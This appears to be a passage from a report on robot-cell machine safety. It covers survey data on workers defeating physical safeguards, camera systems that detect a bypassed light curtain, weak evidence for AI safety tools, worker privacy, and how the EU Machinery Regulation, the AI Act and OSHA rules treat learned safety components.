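A defeated safeguard can leave the stacking cell unprotected for far longer than a hardware failure, as the reliability calculation showed. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), the first large German study of the problem, drew on estimates from about a thousand safety experts and detailed examinations of around 200 machines. The experts, most of whom dealt with metalworking firms, estimated that people had permanently defeated 14 per cent of protective equipment and temporarily defeated another 23 per cent, according to the summary in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006).

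The accident insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and for particular tasks on 17.2 per cent. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a French report on the survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

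The surveys can't establish a trend in defeat. The figure fell from 37 to 27 per cent, and 57 per cent of respondents thought defeat had become rarer over ten years, but the older figure is for metalworking, and the new estimate for the wood and metal sector is 39.6 per cent. The surveys also don't count exactly the same thing, and both rely on the opinions of people who chose to answer. They give little reason to think that metalworking firms have solved the problem.

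| Kind of safeguard | Respondents who say people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as an interlocked gate | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as a light curtain | 14.9% |

DGUV says the figure for protective devices is low because they get in the way less. In the stacking cell, the gate that technicians use is therefore more likely to be tampered with than the curtain.

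People mostly defeat safeguards to get a job done. In the newer survey, 63 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which this happens most, 52 per cent named setting up, and 51 per cent named repair. All three often require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves. Lüken and colleagues found that some special operating modes could not be used without defeating a safeguard. A poor view of the process was an important reason for defeating safeguards. Doing so also made the work faster, and in many cases nobody objected. Operators rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) points out that defeating safeguards is also widespread on newer machines, and that many of these machines lack safe ways to set up, adjust or troubleshoot them.

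Management makes a large difference to how often people defeat safeguards. About half of the respondents to the newer survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Where superiors tolerated this, people defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Defeated safeguards had caused accidents at 36.8 per cent of the tolerant companies and 17.9 per cent of the others. Tolerance may not explain the whole gap, because tolerant companies may be careless in other ways too. One in five respondents had also seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard, usually during installation or testing.

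### Noticing a bypassed curtain

Software can detect a bypassed safeguard by comparing camera images with the safeguard's signal. If the images show a worker walking through an opening while the light curtain guarding it signals that its beams are clear, someone has bypassed the curtain, the curtain has failed or the software is wrong. The same comparison works for a gate that is visibly open while its switch signals that it is closed. Someone can cause this mismatch with a spare actuator, the part that triggers the switch when the gate shuts. DGUV mentions reports of machines delivered with spare actuators.

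This role suits a learned detector better than any other, because each time someone enters, the detector has another chance to notice the bypass. Suppose the network misses a quarter of the people who enter, as Fraunhofer's did on deliberately hard pictures. It would notice a bypassed curtain at the first entry three times out of four, and within five entries 99.9 per cent of the time if the misses were independent. The misses won't be fully independent, but images of two people entering 40 minutes apart differ much more than two frames a thirtieth of a second apart. A detector far too weak to stop the arm reliably could still cut the time a bypass goes unnoticed from a whole shift to about an hour.

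Monitoring software can't do much for the first person who walks in. By the time it has compared the signals, she is already past the curtain, and if processing takes half a second, she may have reached the arm. The alert shortens the period of danger for people who enter after her.

A pallet counter can do part of this monitoring without a camera. Every full pallet leaves through the opening and must interrupt the light curtain's beams, so if the controller counts a new pallet but the curtain registers no interruption, something is wrong. This check has no miss rate to estimate, and the owner should probably add it before buying any cameras. Cameras add coverage where the machine has no such regular event, such as at the maintenance gate.

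The response to an alert matters more than how the software produces it. If half of the superiors already know about the bypass, a message to the supervisor's screen may change nothing. It makes more sense to alert the safety officer as well and include the task that was under way, since the task is usually the reason for the bypass. DGUV Forum describes systems that stop the machine when they detect a bypass. The design rule allows this because it only adds a stop, but a technician who has bypassed the curtain to watch a fault develop would then have a reason to cover the camera too. The slow mode for fault-finding removes the reason to bypass the curtain or cover the camera.

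When asked what helps most to prevent defeat, 72.4 per cent of the safety professionals surveyed chose "intelligent safeguards", ahead of a clear commitment by management at 66.9 per cent. The category covers both control systems that detect defeat and cameras that can tell people from machinery, so it is unclear which the respondents had in mind. The difference matters because a camera that lets trucks through would have to override the curtain.

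### What independent evaluations have found

There is very little independent evidence that camera monitoring prevents injuries. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for studies published from 2018 to early 2024 that measured the effect of a workplace AI tool on injury, illness or death. Two of the 1255 articles qualified. One was low quality, and the other tested a chatbot that sent 94 Japanese office workers and engineers reminders to exercise, which reduced their neck and back pain. The reviewers think it is too early to recommend widespread use of AI for health and safety.

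Researchers have studied camera systems mostly as technology. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*, a review of research and commercial products, found that image-based systems were the largest group. One study it covers tested cameras on a real construction site, including some at the gate that checked for helmets and goggles. A trial like this can show whether cameras detect a missing helmet, but showing that fewer people get hurt takes a different study.

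Vendors report much larger effects. Voxel, which sells camera monitoring, says that the warehouse company Americold had 77 per cent fewer injuries within 12 months. Another vendor's article is titled *Reducing Workplace Injuries by 85% with Computer Vision*. Figures like these come from customers that the vendor selected, and a before-and-after comparison at one company can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of other changes.

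Chance alone can produce a large fall in injuries. A site that averages ten injuries a year will have 16 or more in about one year in 20, and its managers are most likely to buy a safety product after a year like that. If the next year is average, injuries will fall from 16 to 10, or 38 per cent, even if the product does nothing. That is not enough to explain a fall of 77 per cent, but a company that buys cameras often also introduces new training, new managers and new rules for reporting injuries. The vendors may be right that monitoring helps, but only a comparison with similar sites that did not install it would show by how much.

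Most owners have too few injuries to tell whether monitoring reduces them. If 100 stacking cells have an average of five injuries a year between them and monitoring halves that, the owner would expect two or three in the following year. But three or fewer would occur in about one year in four without any improvement. An owner can learn more by measuring things that happen often, such as the number of entries faster than 1600 mm/s and the hours the light curtain is bypassed. The owner can also introduce the cameras in half of the cells first and compare them with the other half.

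### Watching people at work

Software that records near misses also records the workers involved. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate descriptions of a workplace that differed only in whether its new safety system used human supervisors, AI monitoring or both. People expected AI to protect health and safety as well as human supervisors would, but found it less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. They also expected workers to be slightly less satisfied with AI monitoring, by 0.15 standard deviations. When human supervisors worked with the AI, the expected drop was still 0.12.

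The participants judged a description of such a system and did not work under one, so their reactions could be stronger or weaker in practice. Still, they were surprisingly confident in the technology, given how little evidence there is that it reduces injuries. This confidence suggests that workers may rely on the cameras from the first day, before they have seen what the software misses.

Fear of surveillance can also make the data worse. If managers use the log to discipline people, workers will avoid or cover the cameras, and they may stop reporting near misses that the cameras did not record. Nearly half of DGUV's respondents wanted management to take tougher action against people who defeat safeguards. Tougher action may be justified against a manager who orders a bypass, but it would be a poor response to a technician who has no other way to find a fault in the machine.

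EU-OSHA recommends involving workers and their representatives and explaining clearly what the system is for. The developer in EU-OSHA's case study tells customers to make clear that the software prevents accidents and does not monitor performance. Workers can believe this more easily if the system can't do anything else. Bajrami and colleagues expect that processing images inside the camera unit without storing them will become more important for acceptance. The stacking cell needs a person's position, their speed and the state of the curtain, none of which requires a face or a name. Video of an event is useful for working out what happened, but the owner could blur the people in it and delete it after the review.

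## What the law requires of software that performs a safety function

Few requirements under European product law apply to the cameras in the stacking cell as long as they only monitor. If they protect people in place of the light curtain, their software needs the same kind of legal assessment as the curtain. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date.

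### When software counts as a safety component

The regulation defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and could increase the risk if it fails. A safety component is a part that performs such a function, and the definition expressly includes software. The part must also be sold separately, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it. A person-detection program that a cell builder buys as a download can therefore be a separate product that needs its own risk assessment, technical documentation and CE marking. If the builder writes the program, it is part of the machine and is covered by the assessment of the whole cell.

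An owner who makes a substantial modification to a cell becomes its manufacturer in law. Under the regulation, a modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system. Moving the curtain closer to the arm because the cameras detect people earlier would probably qualify, since the cameras would then need a connection to the safety controller. The owner would have to assess the affected machinery again and declare that it conforms, even if the cell dates from before 2027. Installing cameras that only keep a log would not be a substantial modification.

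### Who has to check the software

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. For six categories, which the European Parliament lists in its summary of the law, they must involve a notified body. This is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that perform their safety function through "machine learning approaches" and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with built-in safety systems of this kind, but only those systems need the outside assessment.

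The notified body can examine the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check an individual machine. The last option would suit a one-off stacking cell. If the builder buys a component that a notified body has already assessed, the cell does not need a second outside assessment just because it contains that component. This point comes from the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) as Parliament adopted them in April 2023, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

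Light curtains, other devices that detect people, and logic units that perform safety functions are in a second group with less strict rules. Their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards, the ones on the EU's official list, that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, they too need a notified body.

### Whether a fixed model is "self-evolving"

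Developers usually train a neural network and fix its parameters before selling it, so it does not keep learning in the factory. Because the regulation does not define "self-evolving", it is unclear whether the term covers such a network.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the category of safety components requiring outside assessment includes fixed networks, because their behaviour still comes from learning and they react to situations that nobody programmed them for. Intertek sells the kind of assessment that this reading would make compulsory, but there are good arguments for the reading. The recitals justify outside assessment by features such as dependence on data and opacity, and a fixed network has both. The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules during learning if they could cause a hazardous situation. Few manufacturers would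 therefore sell a safety component that keeps learning, and a category limited to such components would be nearly empty.

The wording favours a narrower reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". The regulation's rules on risk assessment also treat evolution as something that happens after the manufacturer has put the machine on the market. The drafting history also supports this reading. According to euRobotics, a European robotics association, the original proposal listed "Software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems", which lawmakers replaced with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes the regulation as dealing with autonomy and self-learning. Its example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles through experience fits the narrower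 reading.

One recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, but this may not cover a fixed network. Such a network meets the first condition because it can no longer learn. It arguably fails the second because its ability to recognise people comes from training images, not from a programmer's rules.

The dispute currently makes little difference for a camera that replaces the light curtain. The camera is a device for detecting people, so it belongs at least in the second group, and its manufacturer can avoid using a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover learned detection. No such standard exists, and even the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is unfinished. The dispute will matter more once a harmonised standard covers learned detection, because the narrower reading would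 then allow manufacturers to assess these cameras themselves.

The choice between the broad and narrow readings already matters for safety software that does not detect people. Suppose a network estimates how well the arm's brakes are working, and the designer counts that check as part of the safety function. On the broad reading, a notified body must assess the network. On the narrow one, the manufacturer could assess it alone unless it counts as a logic unit. A manufacturer who chooses the wrong reading may have to withdraw the product, so a cautious one would ask a notified body first.

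The European Commission's guide to the regulation does not yet cover AI safety functions. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on them. By October, the group had not fully approved a draft on the subject, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's expert group on machinery approved four other chapters on 5 November, covering protection against corruption, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. IBF expected the complete guide by the end of 2026.

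Even a finished chapter of the guide would not be binding. At the expert group's meeting in April, the trade unions' research institute, ETUI, asked whether the guide could clear up an ambiguity about seat belts on mobile machinery. According to the European Commission's minutes, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide said. The same would apply to anything the guide said about the term "self-evolving".

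### Stops, control systems and records

The regulation turns much of ISO 13850 into law, including the rule that an emergency stop backs up other safeguards and cannot replace them.

Several rules on control systems affect cameras that act as a safeguard. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, so the software must not delay a stop while it checks whether the object in the opening is a truck. If the power or the network connection fails, protective devices must stay fully effective or command a stop. So if someone unplugs a camera that has replaced the curtain, the arm must stop.

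The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may later change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. An owner who retrained the network on site to accept a new type of truck could easily break this rule, for example if the retrained network also classified a worker pushing a trolley as a truck.

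A control system that has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow the machine to be corrected at any time. It must be able to record data on the decisions behind software-based safety functions and keep that data for one year. For the stacking cell, that could mean about 13,000 entries. All machines must keep a record of interventions and uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload.

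These records exist only to show an authority that the machine conforms to the regulation. The rule gives managers no right to use them to discipline workers, which is useful given workers' concerns about surveillance. This limit does not cover a separate log of near misses, so the owner still has to decide who may see that log and for how long.

### Protection against corruption

"Corruption" in the regulation means accidental or deliberate interference with software, data or signals. Connecting another device to the machine, by cable or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that matter for safety. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence when anyone changes its software or configuration.

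These rules address changes such as connecting the camera computer to the robot's controller. Someone with stolen passwords could reach the controller through that computer, and so could a technician who installs an update on the wrong device by mistake. The third draft of ISO 12100 dropped a requirement that designers identify where safety functions are not separated from other functions, and the regulation therefore partly makes up for that omission.

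A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to explain how to meet these requirements. According to IBF Solutions, it aims to keep outsiders from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions. It does not cover IT security in general. The public inquiry on the draft ended in February 2026, and the standards bodies planned to publish the standard in October and add it to the official list before January 2027. IBF's page on the guide, last updated on 11 November, still uses the draft number, prEN 50742, but parts of that page are older.

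A delay would also affect ordinary safeguards. If no listed standard covers the corruption requirements, the maker of a conventional light curtain with digital connections may need a notified body to assess that part, even if the curtain follows long-established standards. The Commission's minutes mention certificates that cover only the new requirements, which would spare manufacturers a full reassessment.

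Many of the position papers sent to the Commission asked it to postpone these rules so that they would start together with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. In April 2026 the Commission did not expect a postponement. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B", which seems sensible because the standard and the law were due within three months of each other.

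### The AI Act and the 2028 deadline

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These would have applied to many AI safety components in machines, on top of the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, ended their direct application to machinery. It requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

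The AI Act still determines which systems in machines are high-risk. Broadly, these are safety components, or products in their own right, that need third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects which systems will have to meet the 2028 requirements.

Those requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and the potential for human oversight, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland, where the new rules will apply directly, also lists monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Data governance could matter most for software that detects people. Under the AI Act, developers have to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, such as a shortage of pictures of wheelchair users.

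Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This differs from the emergency stop on the fence, which stops the arm but may leave the camera software running. If someone stops the software while it is acting as the safeguard, the resulting state is safe only if the arm stops too or another safeguard takes over.

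Article 14 also calls for overseers to be able to disregard or override the system's output. That makes sense for software that recommends whom to hire, but an operator who overrides a person detector's stop has defeated a safeguard, and the Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to be hard to bypass. The Commission will have to reconcile these requirements in the delegated acts. It could let people override the software only to stop the machine, and allow exceptions only in the lockable, reduced-speed operating mode that the regulation already provides for.

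Until the Commission adopts machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. This may not help much at first, because delays to those standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

### The industry's case and the workers' side

Industry objected to outside assessment from the start. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies, pointed out in its paper on the Commission's proposal that the law had not previously treated the products on the new high-risk list differently. It asked for 30 months in which machines that met the old directive would still be acceptable, and lawmakers allowed 42. euRobotics warned that compulsory certification would make AI in safety-related applications "very complex" to approve and use, though it accepted that the proposal would not require certification for robot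 cells as such.

The complaint about complexity seems exaggerated. Certification adds cost, but most of the difficulty is in showing how rarely a network misses people, and a manufacturer would have to do that for its own risk assessment anyway. The complaint about duplication is much stronger. Under the original plan, the maker of a vision system might have needed separate assessments for the AI component and the machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that one assessment should now be enough in principle. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

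That uncertainty gives trade unions grounds to object. Lawmakers have replaced written protections with a promise of future ones, and industry will lobby over their wording. The ETUC has a similar complaint about "tolerable risk" in ISO 12100, where it wants to keep the wording of the law.

Workers may also lose the right, under the AI Act, to be told before their employer uses a high-risk system at work, as may their representatives. The delegated acts are not required to reflect this duty, and the Machinery Regulation is a poor place to add it because it mainly binds manufacturers. Older EU law on health and safety at work limits the loss, since it already requires employers to consult workers about new technology. But workers may not learn from that consultation that a neural network now controls whether a machine's arm stops for them, so the specific duty would be worth restoring.

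### The camera system in each role

Regulation 2026/1744 also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The provider decides the intended purpose. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or automate work do not count. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so a provider can't avoid the rules by calling a safeguard a productivity tool.

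The table shows how this definition and the one in the Machinery Regulation apply to the four monitoring roles and to two roles in which the cameras replace the curtain.

| Role of the cameras | Safety function? | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording near misses | No | No |
| Warning people | Unclear | Possibly |
| Asking the ordinary controller to slow or stop the arm | No, if the cell is safe enough without it | Probably not |
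| Reporting a bypassed curtain | No, unless the designer counts it as a diagnostic check | Not for an alert alone |
| Stopping the arm in place of the curtain | Yes | Yes, at least until a harmonised standard covers it |
| Overriding the curtain for trucks, or resetting the cell | Yes | Yes, at least until a harmonised standard covers it |

Warnings are the hardest case. A lamp that warns people to keep away from the arm is clearly meant to reduce a risk, which fits the AI Act's definition. Under the Machinery Regulation, the question is whether its failure would increase the risk. A failed lamp leaves the risk no higher than in a cell that never had one, unless people have come to rely on it and no longer look at the arm. The early slowdown raises the same question, although the curtain still stops the arm if the slowdown request never arrives.

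The manufacturer should state in the instructions that the curtain provides the protection, and the risk assessment should show that the cell is safe enough without the cameras. Sales material also counts towards a system's intended purpose under the AI Act, so a vendor who advertises fewer injuries will find it hard to argue that its software has no safety purpose. But these rules give vendors a reason to describe a useful warning as a convenience, and workers may then get less information about what it can and can't detect.

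### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of CE marking for industrial machines. OSHA's rules require employers to make sure that the machines they use are safe, whoever built them. The general rule on machine guarding requires one or more methods of protecting people and gives electronic safety devices as an example. If a machine's point of operation could injure someone, its guarding must follow any appropriate standard or, if there is none, keep the operator's body out of the danger zone during the cycle.

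OSHA has no standard specific to robots. Employers and builders mostly use voluntary consensus standards, such as the ANSI B11 series on machine tools and ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. OSHA can cite employers under the general duty clause, which requires workplaces to be free of recognised serious hazards, and it may use a consensus standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. An American owner who replaced the stacking cell's curtain with a neural network would therefore need no certificate beforehand, but might have to justify the decision to an inspector after an accident.

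The rule on mechanical power presses is much more specific. It applies the hand speed of 63 inches per second to light curtains as well as to start buttons. With the stacking cell's 0.45 seconds, this would give a distance of 720 mm, which does not include the 128 mm that ISO 13855 adds for reaching through the beams.

The press rule also includes an early requirement for outside assessment. In 1988, OSHA allowed presses to start a stroke automatically once the operator's hands had left the light curtain, but only if an OSHA-recognised third party validated the system. OSHA later found that no organisation had taken on this validation, so employers could not use the method. European makers of learned detectors could face the same problem if too few notified bodies can assess neural networks.
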